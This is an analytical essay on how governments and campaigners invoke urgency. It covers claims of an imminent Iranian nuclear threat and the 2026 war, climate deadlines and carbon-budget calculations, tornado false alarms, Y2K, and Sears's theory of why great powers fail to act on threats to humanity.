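Many of the most alarming claims about Iran concerned its nuclear "breakout time". This is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, usually meaning uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. It is roughly

*breakout time = enrichment work still needed / work the centrifuges can do per day*

Engineers measure the work of enriching uranium in separative work units. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 190 units from natural uranium, but only two or three from uranium already at 60 per cent. If a bomb needs 25 kilograms and a plant can do 10 units a day, the job takes about sixteen months from natural uranium and about a week from 60 per cent.

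By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) estimates that Iran could then have made weapons-grade material for several bombs within a week. Iran would probably have needed about six months to build warheads, because scientists would have had to turn the uranium into metal, shape it, surround it with precisely timed explosives and make the device fit on a missile.

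A one-week breakout time therefore does not mean that a bomb is a week away, or that anyone has started to make one. A country can remain a week from breakout for years.

In February 2026 Trump's chief negotiator, Steve Witkoff, said that Iran was "probably a week away" from having bomb-making material. A working plant could have enriched Iran's uranium from 60 to 90 per cent in about that time. But Iran apparently had no working plant, because the 2025 strikes had wrecked its two operating enrichment sites, and most of the uranium was probably buried in tunnels. Until Iran rebuilds and has centrifuges running, no one can calculate its breakout time, which is the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching. When CNN asked Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whether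 Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb, he answered "no".

However, inspectors had not seen a third enrichment site that Iran had declared at Esfahan, and they could not confirm where all the uranium was. A government that fears a hidden plant cannot prove that one exists, and may find out too late. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer who teaches at Duke University, writes in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) that uranium enriched to 60 per cent could be used in a crude bomb without further enrichment. These are good reasons for inspections and some margin of safety, but they are not evidence that Iran was building a weapon in February 2026.

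### The case for the war and the replies

Defenders of the attack argue that the *Caroline* test, which arose from an attack on a steamboat, is less suited to nuclear missiles. Rubinstein wrote that a state cannot be required to wait until a self-declared enemy has a nuclear warhead ready to launch. On this view, self-defence would be futile by then, so the state's last effective opportunity to defend itself comes before the enemy has the weapon.

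Dunlap supports this with earlier statements by American governments and experts. In 2016 the Obama administration listed several factors for judging imminence, including the scale of the likely harm and whether there would be other chances to act. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, rejected a test based only on timing. Some thought the important question was whether a state that failed to act now would be unable to defend itself once the attack began. Thirteen years earlier, Dunlap had concluded that Iran did not yet pose an imminent threat. He reversed that view because both the facts and the law had changed.

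This is the best argument for the war, and a purely temporal test does seem wrong for weapons that can destroy a city in minutes. But the argument requires evidence that this really was the last chance. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), which defends the strikes as meeting even the *Caroline* test, cites a "breakout capacity of zero", presumably meaning a breakout time of zero. It also cites a July 2024 American estimate of one or two weeks, which predates the June 2025 strikes that destroyed the centrifuges. Measured by breakout time, Iran was further from a bomb in February 2026 than it had been a year earlier. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, Israeli scholars quoted by D'Alessandra, think this made the new operation harder to justify than the one in June 2025.

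Rubio gave a more specific deadline, saying that in a year to a year and a half Iran would have so many short-range missiles and drones that nobody could stop it from doing what it liked, including pursuing a bomb. He called this crossing the "line of immunity". If he was right, Iran would have crossed it between March and September 2027. The bombing did not need a year of preparation, so there was still time for diplomacy. Each month of delay may have made the war bloodier, as a supporter could argue, but that doesn't show that waiting had become impossible.

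It is also the argument of a state that fears a shift in power and doubts that any agreement will hold, which is the commitment problem behind many preventive wars. Some of the military evidence concerns opportunity more than danger. Dunlap points out that Iran had lost more than 70 air defence systems and radars in 2025 and was trying to buy replacements. This made February 2026 a good time to attack Iran, but an enemy's weakness does not show that self-defence is necessary. Governments facing an imminent attack also seldom get to choose when to act, yet Just Security cites reports that the exact timing depended on a chance to kill Khamenei, and that Trump had held back in January partly because defences against Iranian retaliation were not ready.

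Critics also doubt that diplomacy had failed. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said on 27 February that Iran had agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium. The Straits Times' *Questions cloud Trump’s case for war against Iran* quotes him as believing that the talks had "cracked that problem". Mediators had scheduled technical meetings for the following week. American officials answered that Iran was not serious, wanted to keep enriching after a pause and refused to discuss its missiles. As a mediator, the minister had an interest in sounding hopeful, and the talks could well have collapsed. Even so, with further talks scheduled, it is difficult to claim that there was no moment for deliberation.

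The argument that the war was already under way avoids all these problems, because a state already at war does not need to show that each new attack is imminent. Rubinstein cited a 2016 speech in which Brian Egan, one of his predecessors, made this point about armed groups. Rubinstein also argued that the ceasefire of June 2025 was only a pause, since all sides continued to prepare for more fighting. Dunlap and several military lawyers agree.

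Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* replies that this argument confuses two bodies of law. One regulates how states fight and applies during any armed conflict, which can begin with the capture of a single soldier. The other governs whether a state may resort to force. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make the 2022 invasion lawful. The administration had also said repeatedly that the war with Iran was over. Trump announced its "Official END" in June 2025, and in October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended.

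That record makes the memorandum hard to believe. Its argument also depends on the claim that a ceasefire does not end a conflict as long as both sides keep planning for more fighting. If that is right, rivals such as Iran and Israel may never be legally at peace, and either could attack at any time without showing that anything had changed.

### Who accepted the claim

Trump made a securitising move. He named the American people, troops and allies as the referent objects and presented a war as the only way to protect them. But he posted the video of his speech more than an hour after the strikes had begun, so he was asking people to accept an exceptional measure he had already taken.

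Congress, the audience with the clearest power to authorise a war, did not authorise this one. Officials had briefed its senior members a few days earlier on the expected Israeli strike. One of them, the Democratic senator Mark Warner, said afterwards that there had been no imminent threat to the United States. But by the end of March both chambers had narrowly rejected resolutions to restrain the president. Those votes allowed the war to continue, but they are poor evidence that a majority believed an attack had been imminent, because members could have cast them out of party loyalty or reluctance to undercut troops in combat.

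Even some of the president's own officials did not accept the claim. In mid-March the director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

Most allies did not accept the claim of imminence either. According to D'Alessandra's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), many refused to let the United States launch attacks from bases on their territory. Britain at first withheld the use of Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. Twenty-two countries later agreed to help, but only by escorting tankers once the fighting had stopped or by supporting defensive operations. Israel was the exception, but it was a partner in the attack.

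Governments were much more willing to condemn attacks that had already happened. Security Council Resolution 2817, which denounced Iran's strikes on its neighbours, had 136 co-sponsors, according to *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Iran made a similar legal appeal when its Mission to the UN protested that the bombing of its nuclear sites violated the 1981 resolution on Osirak.

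Lewis and Zengerle, reporting for Reuters in April, describe polls showing that the war was unpopular with Americans as fuel and food prices rose. People can believe a threat is real and still think a war is too expensive, so a better test of whether they believed it would be a poll from the first days of March asking whether Iran had been about to attack.

In 2002 Bush presented Congress with a frightening and largely false account of Iraqi weapons, won its formal consent and then invaded. In 2026 Trump claimed, with little evidence, that a threat from Iran was imminent. He persuaded few of the audiences that mattered, but the war went ahead anyway. Presidents of both parties have long asserted a broad power to use force without Congress, so Trump did not need anyone to accept the claim before he gave the order. The claim may have served mainly to defend his decision against criticism. Lieblich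 suspects that Rubio's version was meant to excuse the failure to ask Congress.

Because the claim of imminence met a weak response, the United States fought without bases it wanted, and its allies stayed out of the effort to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had largely closed and which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. Someone who sees securitisation as a gradual process could argue that Washington had accepted Iran as a security threat decades earlier, and that Trump was drawing on that acceptance. This would help explain why Congress tolerated the war, but not why it began in February 2026.

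### The war by December 2026

The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum in June that gave negotiators about 60 days to reach a full settlement. By early July, Trump was already willing to let the talks run past the August deadline, according to *US envoys had 'positive' discussions in Qatar on Iran* (Gungor, 2026). The deadline passed without a settlement. In late September, Reuters reported thousands of deaths over seven months and said both ceasefire agreements had quickly unravelled (*US, Iran return to indirect diplomacy as Trump rejects proposal*, Geo News, 2026).

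Iran's enriched uranium survived the strikes. In May the IAEA still put the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, most of it believed to be under the bombed sites, according to AP's *US and Iranian negotiators reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire*. Vice President JD Vance spoke that month of substantially setting back the nuclear programme, a more modest aim than Trump's promise that Iran would never have a weapon.

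In November, after his party's heavy losses in the midterm elections, Trump called new attacks "highly unlikely" if the talks made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). On 1 December he said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, and Iran's chief negotiator threatened to stop all oil exports from the Gulf unless the Americans lifted their naval blockade (IBTimes UK, *Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either*). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said that talks could resume if Washington was serious, while the commander of the Revolutionary Guard's navy declared the strait closed and promised to break the blockade (National Herald, *Iran’s FM says diplomacy still possible if US shows seriousness*). But the strait was not completely closed. In November Gulf producers exported about 80 per cent as much oil as before the war,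 about two-thirds of it through the strait in convoys under American protection.

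## Fixed dates: climate deadlines and what happens when they pass

Climate campaigners have often named a year, whereas American officials who called the danger from Iran "imminent" rarely gave a date. The campaigners' best-known deadline comes from a Guardian headline, *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (2018). The article covered a new report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. School strikers and the protest group Extinction Rebellion adopted the 12-year figure.

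The 12-year deadline came from the IPCC's work through a series of steps that each left something out. The IPCC had not forecast a catastrophe for 2030, though 2030 now looks like a fairly good estimate of when warming will pass 1.5°C.

### From a treaty goal to "12 years"

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the temperature targets back to a 1992 treaty, in which governments agreed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" without saying how much interference is dangerous. Scientists and negotiators considered several ways to measure it, including sea level and the concentration of greenhouse gases, and settled on the average global temperature. From the mid-1990s they increasingly treated 2°C above the pre-industrial level as the limit. According to Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's special report on climate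 change at 1.5C*, a later expert review found that 2°C was not a "guardrail up to which all would be safe". In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to pursue a limit of 1.5°C as well.

Peak warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so each temperature limit corresponds to a roughly fixed total of emissions, called a carbon budget. Dividing the remaining budget by a year's emissions gives the number of years it would last at that rate.

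In *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, the IPCC report's summary, Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) put the remaining carbon dioxide budget at 420 billion tonnes for a 66 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C and 580 billion for a 50 per cent chance. Emissions were 42 billion tonnes a year, and at that rate the budgets would last 10 and about 14 years. With another standard way of measuring global temperature, the budgets were 570 and 770 billion tonnes, or about 14 and 18 years. The budget would therefore run out between the end of 2027 and early 2036, depending on the chosen probability and temperature measure.

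The IPCC also expected warming to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The earliest date was then 12 years away, and Asayama and colleagues think the slogan came from that date. In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, Wagner and Samaras trace it instead to the emissions cuts in the same report. In modelled futures that kept warming to about 1.5°C, emissions in 2030 were about 45 per cent below their 2010 level.

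The 12 years could therefore mean the time left before a harm or the time allowed for part of the remedy. Myles Allen, a lead author of the report, rejected both meanings in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019). His best estimate was that warming would reach 1.5°C in about 2040, and he doubted that another quarter of a degree by 2030 would feel like Armageddon to most people. As for the remedy, emissions could halve by 2030 only if they started falling immediately, so nobody could wait 12 years to begin cutting them.

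On the day the IPCC published the report, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that "we are running out of time" (*Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report*, 2018). Because the warning gives no date, the passage of time can't disprove it, but a finance ministry can't use it for planning.

### The same calculation in 2026

According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), 150 billion tonnes of the budget for 1.5°C remain, and the world will have emitted 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. So

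*150 / 43.3 ≈ 3.5 years*

Counting from the start of 2027, the budget runs out in mid-2030. That assumes constant emissions followed by a sudden stop, which nobody expects. If emissions instead fall to zero in a straight line, they add up to half of what they would have been at a constant rate. The last moment to begin is therefore

*latest start = date the budget runs out at current emissions − half the length of the phase-out*

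| Length of the phase-out | Latest start |
|---|---|
| None (everything stops at once) | Mid-2030 |
| 5 years | End of 2027 |
| 7 years | Start of 2027 |
| 20 years | Mid-2020 |
| 30 years | Mid-2015 |

The last two rows assume that past emissions equalled today's, which is a reasonable approximation because emissions grew by only 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade. A seven-year phase-out starting now would have to cut annual emissions by about 6 billion tonnes each year, or 14 per cent of the current level. Emissions from fossil fuels fell by about 5 per cent in 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown. The action deadline has passed for any phase-out that governments might realistically carry out, although the temperature has not yet reached the limit.

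Other current estimates give somewhat different dates. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts the remaining budget at 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, which would last until 2029. For an 83 per cent chance, the budget is 30 billion tonnes, which would run out before the end of 2026.

Estimates of the remaining carbon budget also change for reasons unrelated to emissions. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, but the estimate stayed at 130 billion because scientists found that warming had increased less than they expected. The Global Carbon Project's figure fell by only 20 billion tonnes in a year, from the 170 billion in heise online's *Global CO₂ emissions rise in 2025 despite all progress* (2025). These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in 2018 about how the climate responds to emissions,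 which was 400 billion tonnes in either direction, nearly as large as the smallest budget. A public countdown clock that shows seconds implies more precision than the science supports.

Projecting the temperature gives a date without using the carbon budget. IGCC's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026), from a group that updates the IPCC's main indicators every year, puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and its rate at 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.13°C to 1.5°C would take a little under five years, which again gives about 2030. So far, the campaigners' date has held up better than Allen's best estimate. They had no better evidence than he did, but they chose the early end of the range, and warming has sped up since.

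### The case against deadlines

Asayama and colleagues expect governments under pressure from a deadline to look for ways to extend it. One way is to allow an overshoot, in which warming passes 1.5°C and later comes back down. If the carbon budget only has to balance when warming returns to 1.5°C, governments gain decades.

The goal has largely shifted from staying below 1.5°C to returning to it by 2100. Climate Analytics, which strongly supports the 1.5°C limit, concedes in *Why stronger 2030 targets along with 1.5°C-aligned 2035 targets are essential* that halving emissions by 2030 may no longer be feasible. It describes a path on which warming peaks below 1.7°C and returns to the limit before 2100. The UN's latest figures are also based on a return to 1.5°C by the end of the century. That would require greenhouse gas emissions to fall from their 2025 level by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45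 per cent by 2035, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), but the measures countries have planned would achieve at most 8 and 15 per cent.

It is less clear that the deadline caused the extension. The IPCC's 2018 pathways already relied on removing 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. Once a temperature limit is out of reach, aiming for a low peak and a return to the limit is also better than giving up. The objection is strongest where the later date depends on carbon removal that barely exists. Carbon removal other than tree planting and similar methods now offsets less than half an hour of the world's fossil emissions each year, according to the Global Carbon Project.

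Solar geoengineering could also extend a deadline. The usual proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would cool the planet quickly without removing any carbon dioxide. Asayama and colleagues compare this to borrowing time that must be repaid through large-scale carbon removal. Without that removal, the spraying would have to continue indefinitely. They cite psychological research in which people who were short of something borrowed too much of it. That is a reason for caution, but choices in a laboratory game are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do.

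They also object that a countdown suggests sudden catastrophe at the deadline, when most effects of climate change are gradual or intermittent. The observed global temperature reached 1.5°C in 2024, a year warmed by the El Niño weather pattern, and fell to 1.39°C in 2025 (Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*), without civilisation collapsing. But some parts of the climate system may have thresholds. The IPCC expected coral reefs to decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C, and thought that ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica might become unstable somewhere between the two. The slogan was wrong to suggest that there was a single threshold for everyone and that the year it would be reached was known.

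The remaining objections are political. A deadline may serve as a pretext for emergency powers, reward policies that meet a numerical target whether or not they are fair, alienate people who were not already worried, and discredit climate science if the date passes without an obvious disaster.

### What a date is good for

Wagner and Samaras agree that the 12-year deadline was too precise, but defend it anyway. The average car on the road is about 12 years old, and power plants last much longer, so a target about a decade away focuses attention while leaving time to replace equipment. In *Don't kill climate deadlines*, a blog post replying to Asayama and colleagues, Sou (2019) points out that no one can draw up a plan without dates. Governments usually plan five or ten years ahead, so a large cut in emissions by 2030 required plans by the end of 2020. Sou would accept missed deadlines, because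 people often finish late a task they would never have started without a deadline.

She also cites experiments by Meng Zhu and colleagues, who found that a longer deadline can make a task seem harder and lead people to put it off. This finding supports setting milestones, though a student with an assignment is a poor model for a government that will be out of office by the deadline.

The claim that dates mobilise people is plausible but hard to test. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC's report, so the 12-year deadline cannot have started the movement, although it became one of its slogans.

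There is better evidence that fixed dates help hold governments accountable. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government closed a coal plant early and lowered the motorway speed limit, partly to reduce nitrogen pollution. It roughly met the target, in part because the pandemic reduced emissions. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court found that the national climate law was not detailed enough about the years after 2030, and parliament brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. LSE's *Global Trends Summary* (2026) counts more than 3,600 climate cases filed since 1986, over three-quarters of them since 2015. That count doesn't show that dated targets caused the increase, but judges can rule much more easily on a missed percentage target than on a vague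 promise.

The courts enforced dates by which a government had to act, but no court could have enforced "12 years to limit climate change catastrophe", because it doesn't specify who must act or how much they must cut.

### Was climate change securitised?

Campaigners made securitising moves. Extinction Rebellion said human survival was at stake, and demanded that Britain declare an emergency and reach net zero emissions by 2025, far faster than ordinary policy would allow.

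Many parliaments and local governments have at least adopted the term "climate emergency". Darebin, in suburban Melbourne, was the first to declare a climate emergency, in 2016 (Quartz's *Climate emergency declarations cover 14 percent of the world population*). The British House of Commons passed a climate emergency motion on 1 May 2019, and the Irish parliament followed about a week later. The Climate Emergency Declaration campaign counts 2,366 jurisdictions that have declared an emergency. They are in 40 countries and have over a billion inhabitants.

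Climate emergency declarations did not generally lead to exceptional measures. There is no shared definition of a climate emergency, and most declarations gave officials no new powers. Canada's House of Commons declared one on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of a major oil pipeline. Less than a year later, many of the governments that had made such declarations closed schools and confined people to their homes because of Covid-19, so they had emergency powers and were willing to use them.

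The declarations led to ordinary policy, especially in local government, where many councils adopted targets and action plans. The campaign cites an estimate that British declarations and the plans that followed will have saved about 2.5 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, more than the country emits in six years at its current rate. The saving depends on councils carrying out plans that later councillors can cancel.

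Some councils have already rescinded their climate emergency declarations. In July 2025 Durham County Council, newly controlled by the right-wing party Reform UK, rescinded its 2019 declaration and declared a "care emergency" instead (Brown, *Reform-led council rescinds climate declaration*, 2025). By March 2026, seven Reform-led councils had dropped their climate targets and three had rescinded their declarations, according to *7 out of 9 Reform-led councils have scrapped climate targets* (Grantham Research Institute, 2026). Kent replaced its net zero plan with an energy efficiency plan (LSE, 2026). Councils could end these emergencies by a simple vote, and no special powers lapsed when they did. By the tests used here, the declarations expressed political urgency in the language of security.

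US President Joe Biden considered declaring a national climate emergency in 2022 but decided against it. In January 2025 Donald Trump, who wanted more fossil fuel production, declared a national energy emergency, which federal agencies used to speed up permits for oil, gas and coal projects. Asayama and colleagues had warned that others could co-opt the rhetoric of emergency, though they were thinking of geoengineering and authoritarian climate policy. Trump's declaration supports that warning only loosely at most, because he did not need climate campaigners' example to declare an emergency.

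In a 2021 article summarised in Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies*, James Patterson and colleagues suggested that framing an issue as an emergency could focus attention and give new groups a platform. It could also overwhelm people, deepen polarisation, or encourage quick fixes and a return to normal when lasting change is needed. Fast decisions leave less time to find politically feasible solutions, and may curtail people's rights, especially where democracy is weak. They recommended the emergency frame as one tool among several.

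Five years later, their worry about polarisation seems more justified than their worry about rights, at least in Britain. But Reform opposes net zero as a whole, so it would probably have cancelled the same plans even if they had had a less alarming name. In experiments on news stories, the word "emergency" itself made little difference.

Governments may still securitise climate change later, for another purpose. The political scientist Thomas Hale argues in *Eleven years to save the planet?* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2019) that worsening damage will threaten the survival of some regions, while the shift away from fossil fuels will threaten some industries and regimes. Governments will then be under pressure to protect people from immediate harm, with less money and attention left for cutting emissions. On this view, the political deadline for prevention comes before any physical one,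 and a threat can become easier to securitise while the most useful response becomes harder to carry out.

Few people still believe the target can be met in its original form. Total carbon dioxide emissions will reach a record in 2026, although those from fossil fuels will probably fall by 0.4 per cent (Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026*, 2026). The researchers attribute that fall largely to the war on Iran, which cut oil use, while growth in solar and wind power and electric vehicles offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise have caused.

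### Forecasts that have expired

Some data support the fear that deadlines discredit climate science. For *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 forecasts of climate-related apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them had expired without the predicted event. About 43 per cent of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date, and these forecasts were more visible online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their forecasts and other people in fewer than half of theirs, so the public mostly heard from the more confident and less qualified forecasters.

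*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from the researchers' university, adds that the apocalypse has always been about 20 years away. The average was 22 years for the 11 forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years for the 68 made later. These averages are misleading. At least 37 of the 68 later forecasts must have expired by 2020, so their horizons were 20 years at most, and many were much shorter. The others must have had much longer horizons to bring the average up to 21. Forecasters seem to give either very short deadlines or distant dates that they may not live to see.

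Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts will make people lose trust, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, but they counted forecasts and did not measure whether audiences lost trust.

The expired dates also failed in different ways. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He was predicting when the harm itself would happen, and he was wrong. In August 2008 the campaigner Andrew Simms gave the world 100 months before a climate tipping point, a period that ran out at the end of 2016, as Hayes (2021) notes in *The climate emergency*. Simms was describing a point of no return, so if he was right, people in 2017 would have noticed nothing unusual because the damage would come later. A quiet year neither refutes nor supports such a warning, but most listeners will probably not ask which kind of date it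 was.

A 2017 appeal in the journal *Nature* is a good test, because its main authors were specific. Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris negotiations, and her colleagues gave the world three years to turn emissions downwards, after which the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". They set targets for 2020 in six areas. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), by the environmental law scholar Jesse Reynolds, checked them as the deadline passed:

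| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric vehicles make up 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Cities upgrade 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Renovation of any kind below 1.5% (2019) |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |

Some of the other targets were too vague to check, and Reynolds found none that the world had met. Emissions fell in 2020, but only because of the pandemic, and then rose again. Renewables passed 30 per cent of electricity and electric vehicles passed 15 per cent of car sales in 2023, three years late. This gives some support to Sou's view of missed deadlines.

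Reynolds thought the episode showed how deadlines do harm, by making supporters despondent and giving opponents an argument to use against them. But the forecast was roughly right. Emissions kept rising, and the 1.5°C target is now almost unattainable except by overshooting it and then bringing temperatures back down. The date also agrees with the calculation above, in which a 20-year phase-out had to begin in mid-2020. The warning reached a large audience, but governments did too little, and on the day it expired it looked much like a false alarm.

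### False alarms in weather warning

Meteorologists have better data on this problem because they issue thousands of warnings and can check each one. In the United States, about three-quarters of tornado warnings have been false alarms. The best evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from a 2009 study in which Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

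Other evidence on the effect of false alarms is mixed. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but also that people's impressions of the false-alarm rate bore no relation to the actual rate. If they hadn't noticed the false alarms, it is hard to see how lost trust could explain their behaviour. In 1996, two hurricanes led to evacuation orders in South Carolina but struck further north. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents afterwards and found that the first false alarm had little influence on what people did about the second storm. Residents could see on television where the hurricane had gone, which probably made the order seem reasonable.

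In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, also from 2015, participants used forecasts and accompanying advice to decide whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms made them slightly less likely to follow the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than a moderate cut in false alarms did. Rode and Fischbeck similarly advise climate scientists to make smaller and shorter-term predictions, state the uncertainty, and build a record that people can check.

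These findings don't apply directly to climate deadlines. A single agency issues tornado warnings, and people learn within the hour whether it was right. The dated climate warnings came from a biologist, a prince, newspaper editors and UN officials, sometimes decades apart. Failed warnings from these people will damage the IPCC only if listeners treat them all as one source, and opponents of climate policy have an incentive to encourage that. The weather studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect exists but is smaller than critics of deadlines fear, and that it depends on whether people understand why the harm did not happen.

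### The deadline that was met

The Y2K problem was a computer fault with an exact date. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many systems would read "00" as 1900. Payrolls, pensions, bank interest and maintenance schedules all depended on such dates. Some systems failed early. In 1997 a grocery shop in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

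Nobody could extend this deadline or dispute that it would arrive, and engineers could test the danger by setting a computer's clock forward. They knew how to fix the problem, though the work was tedious, and most owners of a faulty system had a strong interest in repairing it whether or not others repaired theirs. But with climate change, each country bears the whole cost of its own emissions cuts and shares the benefit with everyone.

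The American government also planned backwards from the date, telling federal agencies to repair their most important systems by 31 March 1999, which left nine months for testing and late repairs. About 92 per cent of those systems were ready on time. The Commerce Department estimated the total cost to American business and government at about $100 billion. Y2K was extremely urgent politically but hardly securitised. Some governments prepared for disorder, and Canada planned to have thousands of soldiers available, but programmers did nearly all of the work, under ordinary budgets and a few ordinary laws.

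Little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. A ground system for American spy satellites failed for several hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Within days, commentators were asking whether the Y2K warnings had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

The sceptics' one good argument was that Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent much less, yet got through the night about as well. The economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. Defenders replied that the late starters relied less on old custom-built programs and benefited from software that American and other companies had already corrected. Both sides are probably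 right about different systems, since waiting is sensible for an office printer but reckless for a bank's central ledger.

The uneventful night did not show whether the Y2K repairs had been necessary, because a repaired system and one that was never in danger behave identically at midnight. The repair records are better evidence, since they list the faults that programmers found when they moved the clocks forward and what each fault would have done. Y2K looked like a false alarm largely because the work had been done. The *Nature* appeal also looked like a false alarm in 2020, even though the work it called for had not been done. Anyone who sets a deadline could make both mistakes less likely by stating in advance what people should expect to see on the date if the work is finished and if it is not.

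## Nuclear weapons: urgency for humanity and urgency for the nation

Nuclear weapons are a harder problem than the faulty computers of 1999, which each owner had a reason to repair whatever other people did. A government that wants to protect humanity from nuclear weapons may have to give up something it believes protects the nation. The political scientist Nathan Sears saw this conflict as the main reason states so often fail to act on threats to everyone. His theory makes little use of dates or deadlines, so it is the chief rival to explanations based on time.

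### Why great powers put the nation first

Sears's dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), starts from the fact that no world authority can declare or handle an emergency on behalf of humanity, so the great powers decide among themselves whether one exists and how to respond. In a separate paper, Sears defined a great power as a state able to threaten humanity's existence, and identified only three, the United States, Russia and China.

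According to the abstract reproduced in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, two accounts of the danger compete for these governments' attention. In "humanity securitisation", the technology threatens everyone, and states must restrain themselves together. In "national securitisation", the danger is a rival who may get ahead, and the answer is to stay stronger. Macrosecuritisation fails when leaders fear the rival more than the common threat. Sears thought the outcome depends on the stability of the distribution of power, the influence of the domestic groups promoting each account, and leaders' beliefs about the threats.

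He studied three cases in detail: the attempt to control atomic energy internationally (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and artificial intelligence (since 2014). *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay summarising the dissertation, lists seven more: nuclear proliferation, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests), the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. The essay counts non-proliferation, nuclear winter, the ozone hole and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

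Sears defines failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to legitimacy presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". This definition tests acceptance and action together, so a government that believes the warning but does too little counts the same as one that ignores it. Reducing a danger is also a much lower standard than neutralising it. The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its programme after signing. The treaty probably reduced the danger from countries that complied, but it did not neutralise the danger from the Soviet Union, which mattered most.

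The offer of hope in this definition implies that there is still time to act, as does Wæver's account of security. But none of the three conditions that decide the outcome explicitly concerns time. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, gave security policy an intergenerational timeframe, much longer than that of an emergency. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, read him as recommending the language of security partly because it would make such dangers seem more urgent. On that reading, urgency is more a result of successful securitisation than a cause of it.

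### Ozone and biological weapons

The ozone layer is the usual example of success. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in it over Antarctica every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase the chemicals out completely, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

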